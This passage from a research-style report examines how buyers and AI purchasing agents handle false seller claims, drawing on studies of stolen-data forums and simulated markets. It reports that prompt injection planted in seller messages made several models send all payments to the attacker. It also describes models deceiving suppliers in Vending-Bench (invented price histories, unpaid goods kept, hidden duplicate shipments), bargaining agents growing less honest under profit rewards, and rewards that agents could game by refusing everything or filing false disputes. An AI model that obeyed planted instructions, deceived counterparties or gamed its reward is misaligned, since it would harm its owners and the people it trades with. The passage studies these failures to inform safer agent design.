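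| What the researchers saw | The forum's whole database, including private messages | Discussions and documents they could read as undercover members |

The Carders.de database showed that the forum's administrators did not enforce its fairly strict entry rules. More than half of the members trading in the lower tier had started trading there before their fifth post, and most of those in the upper tier had entered it before their 150th. The forum had banned 205 of its 2,908 trading members as cheats. These banned members had higher reputation scores than members in good standing, even in the upper tier, and received about as many trade enquiries.

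These results reflect badly on the forum, but they don't prove that buyers ignored warnings. The database recorded each member's reputation only at the time of the leak, so some cheats may have earned good ratings honestly before they started to cheat. Buyers may also have sent many of the enquiries before anyone had exposed the cheats. Other cheats may have praised themselves from second accounts, since the forum had banned 148 members for having duplicates. Trade also continued, with 27 of the 50 private conversations that Allodi and colleagues read ending in an agreement. Carders.de failed in the sense that its ratings and ranks did not help buyers avoid cheats.

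On HackMarket.ru, members with higher ranks generally had better reputations, and the researchers could watch the administrators settle disputes. An accused seller had seven days to reply or lost automatically. In a $390 dispute, the seller never replied and the forum banned him. A $2,800 dispute took 29 days and ended in a ban because the seller's evidence was unconvincing. In a $1,400 dispute, the seller showed that he had never collected the payment, and the administrator cleared him. Sellers were willing to argue for weeks, which suggests that a name on this forum was worth keeping, unlike a chat-room nickname.

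The evidence from HackMarket.ru is much weaker than that from Carders.de. Allodi and colleagues could not count private enquiries there, so their conclusion that honest sellers attracted more business rests on remarks by traders who had checked a seller's standing. The two forums also sold different things. A buyer can run software to see whether it works, but cannot tell from a record how many other people have it.

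All three complaints came from buyers who had paid but received no goods. Payment records and chat logs could settle these cases without the administrator having to decide whether data was accurate, recent or exclusive. The comparison therefore suggests that enforcement can control non-delivery, but it doesn't show that the same rules would have worked for hidden faults in data.

### Which sellers looked trustworthy?

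Two studies looked for signals of honesty that cheats could not imitate. Holt, Smirnova and Hutchings (2016), in *Examining signals of trust in criminal markets online*, analysed advertisements for card data on six forums between 2007 and 2012 to find which features were associated with more positive feedback. Lee's (2021) dissertation, *Understanding Signals Within the Online Stolen Data Market*, covered 1,055 products from 40 vendors in 2018 and 2019 and used the asking price as the measure of a vendor's likely reliability.

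| Feature of the offer | Positive feedback, in Holt and colleagues | Asking price, in Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Customer support | 2.4 times as much | 90% lower |
| Payment method | 93% less with Western Union | 95% lower with instant online payment, about seven times as high with cryptocurrency |
| Replacement of faulty data | Not studied | Nearly five times as high |
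| Positive feedback | Not applicable | 134% higher |

About 78% of the advertisements in the earlier study had no feedback. In the rest, sellers with an established rank received about 21 times as much positive feedback as those without one, and sellers who posted more often also received more. A rank and a posting history take time to build, so they are harder to fake than a promise of good service. But sellers with more complaints also received more praise. Busy sellers would receive more of both, and cheats might post praise to bury complaints, so an agent that saw only the totals could not tell the two apart. Holt and colleagues conclude that buyers could interpret some signals but not others.

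Lee was more pessimistic, concluding that the signals had probably become too mixed for buyers to tell honest vendors from cheats. Lee had expected customer support to go with higher prices, but it went with lower ones. Offers to replace faulty data unexpectedly went with higher prices. The conclusion is plausible, but the study could not test it because it did not observe whether any vendor delivered. A cheat can ask a high price as easily as an honest vendor can. The products ranged from $5 to more than $14,000, and about 69% of the variation in logged prices was between vendors. With only 40 vendors, differences in what they sold could explain much of the pattern.

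Only 3.7% of the advertisements in the earlier study mentioned escrow, and a seller could advertise it and then refuse to use it, so neither study shows that escrow is useless. An agent should count escrow as protection only once a third party holds the money.

In an earlier report to the US Justice Department, *Examining the Structure, Organization, and Processes of the International Market*, Holt and Smirnova (2014) studied 13 forums and found that asking prices for card data were higher on forums that tested sellers' data. Prices were lower where sellers offered free samples, and on the two forums with many complaints of cheating. These are again asking prices, not sale prices, but the pattern is what one would expect if buyers trusted a forum's test more than a sample chosen by the seller.

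### How much of these markets researchers have seen

Marjanov and Hutchings examined 31 studies based on data from these markets. The average study covered only about 17% of a market's lifetime, and few covered its last months, when an exit scam would happen. English-language markets appear in 29 of the 31 studies, although other evidence places many of the criminals in countries where English is not the main language. Only 14 of the 56 markets named in the studies appear more than once, so researchers have rarely checked one another's findings on the same market.

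Most researchers also never see the stolen data, usually for ethical reasons. They study advertisements, ratings and messages, so they know what buyers complained about but not how often the data was bad. Their studies largely leave out invitation-only groups too. If the most reliable sellers did withdraw into such groups, the published evidence makes the trade as a whole look more dishonest than it is.

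Trade in stolen data moved from chat rooms to forums partly because forums kept records of sellers' behaviour. Marjanov and Hutchings report that it has been moving again, to shops and messaging apps, and warn that buyers may lose those records. If trade continues on messaging apps, that would not show that buyers had solved the problem of trust, just as it did not in the chat rooms.

### Was the problem verification or enforcement?

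A recent experiment helps to separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. In *How to Disrupt a Market*, Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026) had 392 people trade for 20 rounds in groups of three sellers and four buyers. Sellers could lie about quality. Buyers learned the truth on delivery, then rated the seller. In some groups, 20% of deliveries failed at random, and buyers were not told that the seller was blameless. In others, random scores replaced 20% of the ratings.

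Failed deliveries cut the gains from trade by 70%. Some of that loss came from the missing goods themselves, but buyers also became less willing to buy, and sales fell by 18%. Corrupting the ratings had no measurable effect on the gains from trade, perhaps because buyers tended to return to sellers they had already used. Trade therefore suffered most when buyers could not tell bad luck from cheating. Buyers of data often face this problem, since a useless record may be fraudulent or may have only recently stopped being valid.

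The failures also helped the largest sellers, whose average market share was 59%, compared with 41% in the undisturbed markets. A seller with one sale in a round had a 20% chance of losing it and looking like a cheat, while a seller with two sales had only a 4% chance of losing both. An agent that blacklists a seller after one failed delivery would put small honest sellers at the same disadvantage.

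Verification and enforcement are hard to separate in practice, because a market can punish only fraud that someone can prove. Most likely, the early markets failed to punish crude fraud, such as taking the money and sending nothing, and better forums reduced it. Hidden faults in the data would have remained a problem even on a well-run forum, and none of these studies shows that a forum solved it.

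If weak enforcement is the main danger, an agent should choose a marketplace by how well it enforces its rules. An agent that read only the rules of Carders.de would have judged it favorably. It would have learned more by checking whether sellers had met the entry requirements, whether banned sellers had worse ratings than the rest, and how past disputes had ended. If the main danger is that claims are hard to verify, a well-run marketplace is not enough, and the agent should pay full price only for claims that it or an independent party can test.

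Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi (2026), in *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange*, propose an independent body for lawful data markets. It would certify the seller's identity, the data's recorded history, what the buyer may do with the data, and that nobody has altered it, but not that the contents are correct. In their simulation, buyers who traded directly with sellers lost money even when they always detected fraud afterwards. Cheats could return under new names, and one fraudulent dataset could harm many buyers before anyone raised the alarm. Checking before the sale was the only function that limited this spread.

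The simulation doesn't use data from real markets, and two of its three authors work for a data-trading company and for the industry alliance that advocates the new body. Still, certificates that sellers could take between marketplaces would address a real problem. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (2016) argues that building a reputation took so much effort that sellers of stolen cards would probably concentrate on one forum. An honest data vendor that has to prove itself again on every marketplace has a similar reason to stay on one.

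### Resale and stale data

Resale harms a buyer only when the buyer's advantage depends on others not having the data. Crop photographs train a model equally well however many firms own them, but a list of companies about to move office loses value to each supplier as more suppliers get it. Suppose the list is worth $1,000 to a furniture supplier who alone has it, but only $100 to each of ten suppliers who all have it. A seller who promises exclusivity to all ten at $600 each collects $6,000, instead of the $600 from one honest exclusive sale.

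Better enforcement would help only if buyers could prove the breach. If the chance that anyone proves it is 10%, the penalty must exceed $54,000 to cancel the extra $5,400 the seller makes from the breach, and few sellers of a $600 list could pay that. A purchasing agent should value such a list at $100 unless the seller is large enough to pay a serious penalty and has agreed to one in writing.

Stale data is easier to detect. Marjanov and Hutchings found that the time since a theft affects the price of stolen data, and they cite reports of people passing off recycled records as a new breach. A lawful seller could also put a new date on an old list. If the list of moving companies loses half its value each month, a three-month-old copy is worth one eighth as much as a fresh one. An agent can ask the seller when it collected each record, and then call a few of the companies.

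The agent should check the list on the day it arrives. If it waits three months and finds that most of the companies have moved, neither the agent nor an arbiter can easily tell whether the list was already out of date when the seller delivered it.

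## Do today's AI agents detect false claims?

A few phone calls would expose an out-of-date list of moving companies, but only if the agent thought of making them. It is hard to say whether today's agents would do so without special training, because most tests record only that an agent made a bad purchase, not how it went wrong. It can go wrong in at least four ways. Suppose a seller promises that 95% of the labels on its crop photographs are correct when only 60% are. One agent might buy the photographs without examining anything. A second might study only the description and the free preview, both of which come from the seller. A third might relabel 30 random photographs, find 12 errors and still conclude that the promise holds. A fourth might find an instruction in the listing for approved buyers to pay at once, and follow it.

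These failures need different remedies. An agent that never checks claims needs a policy on when to check, and one that reads only the seller's material needs access to other sources. One that misjudges evidence needs better reasoning, and one that obeys instructions in listings needs protection from prompt injection. A test that gives agents nothing to check cannot distinguish agents that wouldn't have checked from those that would have checked and found the lie.

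### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project by Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a market in which AI agents represented 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants and contractors, and all the data was invented. If a customer wanted, for example, a restaurant that served empanadas and had free parking, the customer's agent searched a catalogue, asked the businesses' agents about menus and parking, received proposals and paid for one.

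The best models got customers close to the best possible result, but only when the search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received. The researchers estimate that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. If that means the first of two equal proposals is 10 to 30 times as likely to win as the second, the first wins 91% to 97% of the time.

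Accepting the first proposal helps dishonest sellers, because they can reply without checking whether their claims are true. An honest contractor has to look at a calendar before promising to start on Tuesday. The agent also misses what a competitor might have told it, such as that the job needs a permit. Ordinary software could fix this without a better model by collecting proposals for ten minutes and shuffling them before the model reads any, so that a fast answer would no longer win.

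The agents in that market could ask questions for free, but in a test described in Nordqvist (2026), *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, inspecting product details carried an artificial cost. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight language models shop in a simulated store called Tool-Lab. When the models had only a vague instruction and faced this cost, they were less likely to choose the product with the lowest unit price. Nobody lied in this test, but an agent that doesn't open the product details to compare prices would also miss a warning there.

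Chu and Huang found the opposite fault in several 2026 models, which paid for needless tests. These results suggest that current agents are poor at judging when a check is worth its cost, and that small changes in the task may lead them to check too little or too much.

### Relying on what the seller wrote

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Some claimed awards or credentials they didn't have, some said they were very popular, and some made alarming claims about competitors. Others used mild or strong prompt injection.

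Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, resisted all of these tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the false awards, the claims of popularity and the warnings about competitors. Two small models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more money to businesses that claimed credentials or popularity.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave the claimed awards no weight, but it cannot have detected that they were false. Agents in this market could only search, send messages, make proposals, pay and fetch new messages. An agent could not use any of these actions to check whether a restaurant had really won an award, because the only parties it could ask were businesses with something to sell. Claude Sonnet 4 would presumably have given a genuine award no weight either.

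Ignoring claims that nobody can check is a sensible default for a single buyer. If every buyer did it, though, a restaurant would gain nothing from earning a real award that buyers couldn't verify. Lies about quality would no longer fool the agents, but honest sellers would face the problem Akerlof described, in which buyers can't tell which goods are better and so won't pay more for them.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested which parts of a listing affect an agent's choice. Their simulated shop, ACES, showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings for goods such as staplers and fitness watches. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at a screenshot and chose one product for a typical person. To measure how much each feature altered the agents' choices, the researchers generated 500 versions of the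 page for each of eight product categories, randomly changing positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags.

All three models preferred higher ratings, more reviews and lower prices, though to very different degrees. They avoided products with a "Sponsored" tag and favoured those with an "Overall Pick" tag. The experiment assigned both tags at random, so neither gave any information about the product, even though avoiding sponsored products looks like healthy suspicion of advertising. In a real shop, the platform may have its own reasons for endorsing a product, and some sellers buy their reviews, so these signals protect an agent only to the extent that the process behind them is reliable.

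The agents in ACES could not investigate that process. The shop had no product pages or review texts, so an agent that distrusted a rating could only choose another product.

In a second experiment, one seller's AI agent studied competitors' sales and rewrote its product's description without changing the product. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in 25% of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Eight equally popular products would each have a 12.5% share, so for a typical product this means 20% to 48% more sales.

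Some of these rewrites may have just made useful facts clearer. But the buying agents could not tell a clearer description from an invented one, and the reward was the same for both. In the *Toolflation* experiment, sellers told only to get chosen more often began to add false claims.

Other models behave similarly. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments with 17 models in a realistic online shop called ABxLab, varying prices, ratings and psychological nudges. The agents' choices depended heavily on all three and on the order of the products. The researchers describe the models as following simple, brittle rules of thumb. A seller who discovers one can write a listing to fit it.

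### Misreading evidence in plain view

An agent can also use accurate evidence badly. ACES tested this by making one product slightly better than seven otherwise identical ones. When the better product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it about 72% of the time, not far from the 87.5% expected from choosing at random. Claude Sonnet 4 failed about 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never failed. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

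Overlooking a tenth of a star in a product's rating does a shopper little harm, but the same weakness could do much more harm in verification, where a false claim may show up only as a small mismatch, such as a one-digit difference between the serial numbers in a listing and a registry.

Position had a much larger effect. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The estimates by Allouah and colleagues imply these shares instead:

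| Model | Most favoured position | Share | Least favoured position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

A preference for the top row may be reasonable, because real shops often put relevant or popular products there. Preferences between columns are harder to defend, since the models disagreed about which column was best. The bias remained when the agent received the products as a plain list of data without images. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference, so an owner cannot remove the bias that way, but software that shuffles the list would at least stop sellers from profiting by paying for a particular position.

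### Fake shops

Shopping chatbots can search the web, so they can look beyond a single listing. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) reported that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping that weekend. The next day, *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, 2026) warned that scammers were using AI to copy real shops and that shopping agents often couldn't tell the copies from the real ones.

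That warning drew on two pieces of research, according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026). Spokeo, a data aggregator, had found 65 fake shops imitating 60 brands by mid-November. The shops copied logos, photographs and product descriptions, and someone could build one in hours. The count does not show whether any of them fooled an AI agent.

The more informative study is by Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiting. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the results for 6,795 answers. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and in about 9% overall.

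The risky sites in that 9% of answers included shops impersonating a brand, suspected sellers of counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a scammer could take over later. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% advised against it. So about one in twenty of all answers recommended a risky site.

ChatGPT showed twice as many risky sites as Gemini but was the most likely to warn about them, doing so in 24% of the answers that included them. If each chatbot gave a third of the answers, the other two together warned in only about 3% of theirs. A low rate of bad recommendations may therefore reflect a good search engine more than a model's ability to recognise risky sites. An agent that follows links from elsewhere, such as an advertisement or a seller's message, would lose the benefit of the search engine and have to recognise risky sites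 itself.

The chatbots gave risky sites in 16% of their answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery. They sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and told shoppers its goods were guaranteed authentic. A chatbot could have checked this by looking on the brand's main site for a link to the regional one. Podqi recorded only the answers, so its test doesn't show whether Perplexity never looked or looked and accepted the fake shop's description of itself.

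The size of the problem is uncertain. Focal News' account of the Podqi study gives a figure twice as high, more than 18%, for answers that drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website. That figure may include sites that a chatbot consulted but didn't show, or it may be based on a broader definition of risk. Podqi sells protection against such sites, so it has a reason to define risk broadly. The share of risky answers fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, both in September, so any single figure may quickly go out of date. The study used Podqi's own questions, so the results don't show how many shoppers lost money.

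Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* uses a stricter definition. The security company asked four AI assistants about the login pages of large banks and retailers, and found links to attacker-controlled sites in 1.7% of nearly 3,000 answers. The gap between 1.7% and 9% probably reflects the choice of brands as well as the definition, because Podqi found that risky links were about half as common for well-known brands. An agent should be more careful when it looks for a small brand's shop, because fewer genuine pages compete with the fake ones.

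Fake shops are even harder to detect when the real brand has closed. According to Android Authority, one of the fake British shops that ChatGPT recommended was a clone of the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley. The real retailer had gone into administration in January 2026 before Next took it over. Shoppers who ordered from the clone lost their money and exposed their payment details. An agent might have found no official site to compare with the clone, so it needed to find the news that the business had changed hands.

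Spokeo advises shoppers to look for misspelled web addresses, missing phone numbers, prices that seem too good to be true, and warnings on independent sites. The warnings are more useful to an agent than missing phone numbers or low prices, because a scammer can quickly add a phone number or raise prices to a believable level but cannot easily delete a complaint from someone else's site. However, a lack of complaints proves little about a new shop.

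### Obeying the listing

Of the manipulations tested in Magentic Marketplace, prompt injection had the most extreme effects. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent all their payments to the manipulative business when its messages contained planted instructions. False awards had not affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the strong form of the attack did, and only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted it.

An agent that checks more sources may obey planted instructions more often, because any page it opens could contain one. Limits outside the model help more with this failure than with the others. If ordinary software caps each payment and blocks unapproved recipients, a planted instruction can do only limited damage even when the model obeys it. The same limits would not protect against a false label in a dataset from an approved seller.

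### Could the agents have checked?

The tests differ greatly in what they allowed an agent to find out before paying:

| Test | Models | What an agent could check | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic Marketplace | Several from 2024 and 2025 | Nothing independent of the businesses | Haste, belief in sellers' claims, obedience |
| ACES | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Only what one page showed | Misuse of visible evidence |
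| Tool-Lab | Eight language models | Product details, at a cost | Failure to look |
| Podqi's test | ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in September 2026 | The open web | Bad recommendations, but not their cause |
| TruthMarketTwin | GPT-4o | Sellers' ratings before paying, and true quality only afterwards | Trust in ratings and deposits |

None of these tests combined false claims, an independent source that the agent could afford to consult, and a record of whether the agent consulted it. They show that agents often choose badly when sellers try to influence them, but not how often an agent with a fair chance of catching a lie would catch it.

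### Will better models solve the problem?

Some evidence suggests that newer models will help. In ACES, newer models almost always obeyed a budget or a request for a particular colour or brand, while older ones made more mistakes. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical products, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. The small models in Magentic Marketplace were also the easiest to persuade. Most of the models in these two experiments are now more than a year old, so their exact failure rates are a poor guide to how an agent would perform today.

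But progress has not been steady. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the product with the slightly higher rating, while Claude Sonnet 4, which came out later, failed to do so more than a quarter of the time. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. An owner who tested an agent before such an update would know little about how it behaved afterwards.

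Products in use at the same time also differ widely. Perplexity showed risky shops almost four times as often as Gemini in the same month. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes similar differences when a marketing company asked chatbots about a brand it had invented, including questions about a defective product that never existed. ChatGPT gave sound answers to 53 or 54 of 56 questions, while Perplexity failed about 40% of them. Copilot handled neutral questions but accepted false assumptions in leading ones.

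Gemini often refused to treat the brand as real because it could find no trace of it. That is reasonable for a made-up company, but the same check would also reject an honest business that opened last week. A fake brand might also pass the check once somebody had published a few convincing pages about it.

When agents vary widely in how well they detect false claims, a good average protects few people, because scammers can target the agents that are easiest to fool. The owners of those agents may not realise they are vulnerable, just as people with the weaker model in Project Deal didn't notice that they got worse deals.

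An agent can also be good at business without being good at detecting false claims. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three models from September 2026 each started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 on average, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235, which was less than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, had made. These totals depend on pricing and stock as well as on dealing with suppliers, so they can't show which model was best at detecting lies.

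All three models also deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Stronger purchasing agents may therefore increase the number of false claims in a market by deceiving sellers.

Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reported that shopping agents failed nearly half of their tasks in a test by the card company Visa. Gemini and Muse agents scored highest. An agent that can't complete an ordinary purchase isn't ready to shop alone, but these failures aren't evidence that it would believe a seller's false claims.

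Better models will probably make fewer mistakes with numbers shown to them, and they may become harder to hijack through a listing. Whether they check claims at all will depend partly on what their developers reward, since checking takes time and money. But a stronger model cannot make up for missing evidence. In Magentic Marketplace, it could not verify a restaurant's award any better than GPT-4o could, because nothing there could confirm or disprove it. It would need somewhere to look the award up, and it would have to routinely check there before paying.

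## Can an agent be trained to verify?

Developers might teach an agent that routine through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a score, called a reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent trained this way learns whatever earns the reward, so it may not learn to check sellers' claims. Of the two experiments that come closest to training a purchasing agent, one mainly taught a buyer when to refuse an offer, and the other taught buyers and sellers to bargain for profit.

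### A used-car market full of fake sellers

In May 2026, Seth Karten, Cameron Crow and Chi Jin of Princeton University published *Agent Bazaar*. In its simulated lemons market, twelve AI sellers and twelve AI buyers trade used cars over 50 rounds. Only the seller knows whether a car is poor, fair, good or mint. Each round, a buyer sees up to five random listings, each with a description, a price and the seller's rating, and can bid on one car or pass. The buyer learns the car's true quality after paying, then rates the seller.

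One party secretly runs up to nine of the twelve sellers. It has only poor cars but advertises them as better ones, varying the writing style so that the listings look unrelated. When positive ratings for one of these Sybil sellers fall below 30%, the party replaces it with a new identity that starts at 80%.

A mint car is worth $50,000 to a buyer and a poor one $5,000. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a car listed as mint gains $5,000 if the description is true and loses $40,000 if it is false, so bidding is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is below one in nine. Even with three Sybil sellers out of twelve, the chance is one in four, so a random listing is too risky.

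Karten and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 as buyers. With three Sybil sellers, less than 5% of the buyers' spending went to fraudulent listings. With nine, the share was 10% to 17%, and buyers made about six bids per round instead of ten. The models avoided most of the fraud, partly by buying less. They did not use ratings consistently, even though honest sellers' ratings stayed near perfect and Sybil sellers' ratings fell to 40–50%.

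With six Sybil sellers and Gemini buyers, a sceptical prompt cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30% without much effect on the volume of trade. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. The prompt listed the normal price range for each quality of car and included a warning that some sellers misrepresent their cars, with instructions to weigh the description, the seller's rating and the buyer's own past purchases. The price list probably helped only against careless cheats, because a seller can describe a poor car as mint and charge $45,000, which is within the normal range for a mint car.

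Karten and colleagues then trained a small model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. It traded alongside eleven untrained buyers and received this reward:

0.4 × detection rate + 0.3 × buyer's surplus + 0.3 × market health

The surplus is what the cars were worth minus what the buyer paid, scaled to match the other terms. Training was meant to start with three Sybil sellers and add harder markets as the detection rate passed 50%, 70% and 85%. The untrained model's detection rate was already 88%, so the easier stages probably taught it little.

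### Suspicion without checking

The detection rate rose from 88% to 92% after training, but it ranged from 87% to 95% during training, so the improvement is small compared with the usual variation. But the number of Sybil sellers rose from three to about seven over the same period, so keeping the rate steady was some achievement. Training was also short, with only seven rounds of 16 simulated markets each.

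*Agent Bazaar* does not define detection. During training, the detection rate stayed above 87% while the rate of purchases from Sybil sellers stayed below 13%, which suggests that not buying from a Sybil seller counted as detecting it. If so, a buyer that refused every car would have a perfect detection rate and earn the full 0.4 reward for detection. The trained buyer's total reward levelled off near 0.34, less than the 0.37 that a 92% detection rate alone should have earned. Its surplus was therefore probably negative, and it might have scored higher by never buying anything.

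The purchase figures support the same conclusion. At the end of training, the agent bought from Sybil sellers at a rate of 11% and from honest sellers at a rate that fluctuated between 17% and 33%. If these are shares of rounds, between a quarter and two fifths of the cars it bought were fraudulent, far above the one in nine that a buyer of mint cars could afford.

The buyer could not ask for a service history or pay a mechanic to inspect a car, so training could only make it more or less suspicious. If half of the cars listed as "mint" were not, and a $500 inspection always revealed the truth, a buyer that inspected each one and bought only the mint cars would gain $2,000 per listing on average, compared with nothing for refusing them all.

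The paper's headline result is even less informative about fraud. The trained model scored 0.79 on an "Economic Alignment Score", compared with 0.47 before training and 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only a quarter of this score measures resistance to fraud, and the rest comes mainly from a separate task in which firms try to avoid a ruinous price war. By the paper's formula, better fraud detection accounts for about 0.01 of the roughly 0.3 gain.

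### Training agents to bargain for profit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, studied profit as a reward, probably the first one a business would try. Their agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap, not used cars. Each agent had a reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If the buyer's is $2 and the seller's is $1, any price in between benefits both.

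In each round, both agents sent a message and an offer at the same time. They had a deal once the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, and the price was the midpoint. In some versions, one agent knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own and the range for its opponent's. In another version, neither knew the other's price. GPT-5.2 read the conversations and scored the agents on two scales:

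| Score | Honesty about one's own reservation price | Credulity about the other side's claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright | Ignores the claims |
| 1 | Misleads without strictly lying | Engages but is sceptical |
| 2 | Withholds information without lying | Evaluates the claims critically |
| 3 | Is open while pursuing its own interest | Tends to trust them |
| 4 | Helps the other side at its own expense | Trusts them at its own expense |

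In tests of five untrained models where only one agent knew both prices, the informed agents averaged 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, and their uninformed opponents averaged about 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity. The uninformed agents still got the better deals. They did not know the other side's limit, so they opened with offers beyond it about two thirds of the time, and the informed agents conceded too much.

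Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. They rewarded it for the share of the gap between the two reservation prices that it captured, with zero reward if there was no deal. A trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gap, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. A trained seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of the gap, depending on the training algorithm, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the more aggressive algorithm, the untrained buyer paid more than its limit on average, so it lost money.

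Training made sellers less credulous, by 0.26 to 0.65 points, but did not clearly make buyers more sceptical. When neither side knew the other's price, trained buyers' credulity rose by about 0.11, a small increase that appeared in about ten separate training runs. When only the seller knew both prices, trained buyers' credulity fell by 0.10 with one algorithm and did not measurably change with the other.

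A buyer can politely accept a seller's story and still bid low, so accepting these stories may have cost the buyers nothing. The quality of the goods was also never in doubt, and there was always a price that would benefit both sides. The buyers therefore had no profit motive to learn to check anything.

A developer who measures only payoffs could easily miss the fall in honesty, because a seller that lied to get a better price would look like a success. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) also trained Qwen3 models to bargain and, according to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, measured only payoffs.

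### How common rewards go wrong

Several rewards that sound sensible can teach a purchasing agent the wrong habit:

| What the trainer rewards | What the agent may learn |
|---|---|
| Low prices | Buying cheap goods with false descriptions |
| Avoided frauds | Refusing everything |
| Checks made | Checking when the result cannot change the decision |
| Correct verdicts on sellers' claims | Caring as much about a $5 mistake as a $5,000 one |
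| Owners' satisfaction | Leaving out doubts about claims that owners cannot judge |
| Money saved, including refunds | Filing false disputes |

The reward for avoided frauds favors an agent that refuses every offer over one that checks every offer, even though it seems to measure safety. In the earlier example of a dataset priced at 70, 20 out of 100 offers were false and the check caught 90% of those. An agent that refuses every offer avoids all 20 frauds but gains nothing for its owner, while one that checks every offer avoids 18 and gains 1,940.

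A bonus for each check has the opposite fault, because it encourages unnecessary checks. *LocalAgent* (2026), which trains a model to decide when to use a verification tool, limits this problem by labelling training cases in advance according to whether the tool is needed. Using the tool earns a positive reward when it is needed, a smaller one when the need is unclear and a small penalty when it is unnecessary. Failed and repeated calls score worst. The method also caps the reward for a tool call when the final answer is wrong. In a market, though, the labels could quickly become outdated, because the need for a check changes with its price and with the share of honest sellers.

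Owners' satisfaction is cheap to measure but is an unreliable substitute for the truth. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies such substitutes by training a small model to do arithmetic. Each question mentions a classmate's answer, which is right only 30% of the time, and half of the cheap reward is for agreeing with that answer. The trainer can pay to have the model's answers properly marked, and the experiment measures how much proper marking the training needs. For a purchasing agent, proper marking might mean auditing some of its past purchases.

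Rewarding an agent for recognising a reliable seller can also make it less accurate. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer questions with advice from two other agents, one always right and one always wrong. The models could see how both advisers had answered in five earlier rounds. When rewarded only for correct answers, the models learned little from this history. Adding a reward for naming the reliable adviser cut one model's accuracy on coding questions from 76% to 55%, because the model looked for clues in the current answers instead of studying the history.

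Accuracy rose to 89% when the model had to judge the advisers by their history before seeing their current answers. A purchasing agent could similarly assess a seller's record before reading its new listing, but this might make exit scams more effective. When Zhou and colleagues had the reliable adviser start giving wrong answers, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash using the same two-step method fell by more than 40%.

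### A better training market

The reward should be the owner's real outcome, which is the value of what the agent bought minus the price and the cost of any checks. A simulator can include harm that a real owner might never discover, such as using the records of patients who did not consent. Training only on owners' feedback would miss such harm.

An agent would learn slowly from this reward because luck affects each result. In the dataset example, it would need to try each method about 90 times before the benefit of checking stood out clearly from chance. If only 8% of claims were false, it would need about 1,300 tries. The simulator could reduce this noise by replaying the same offer with and without a check. It could also reward each decision by its average result instead of the result of a single try. Chu and Huang calculate these averages exactly to grade models in their benchmark, and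 a trainer could use them as a reward.

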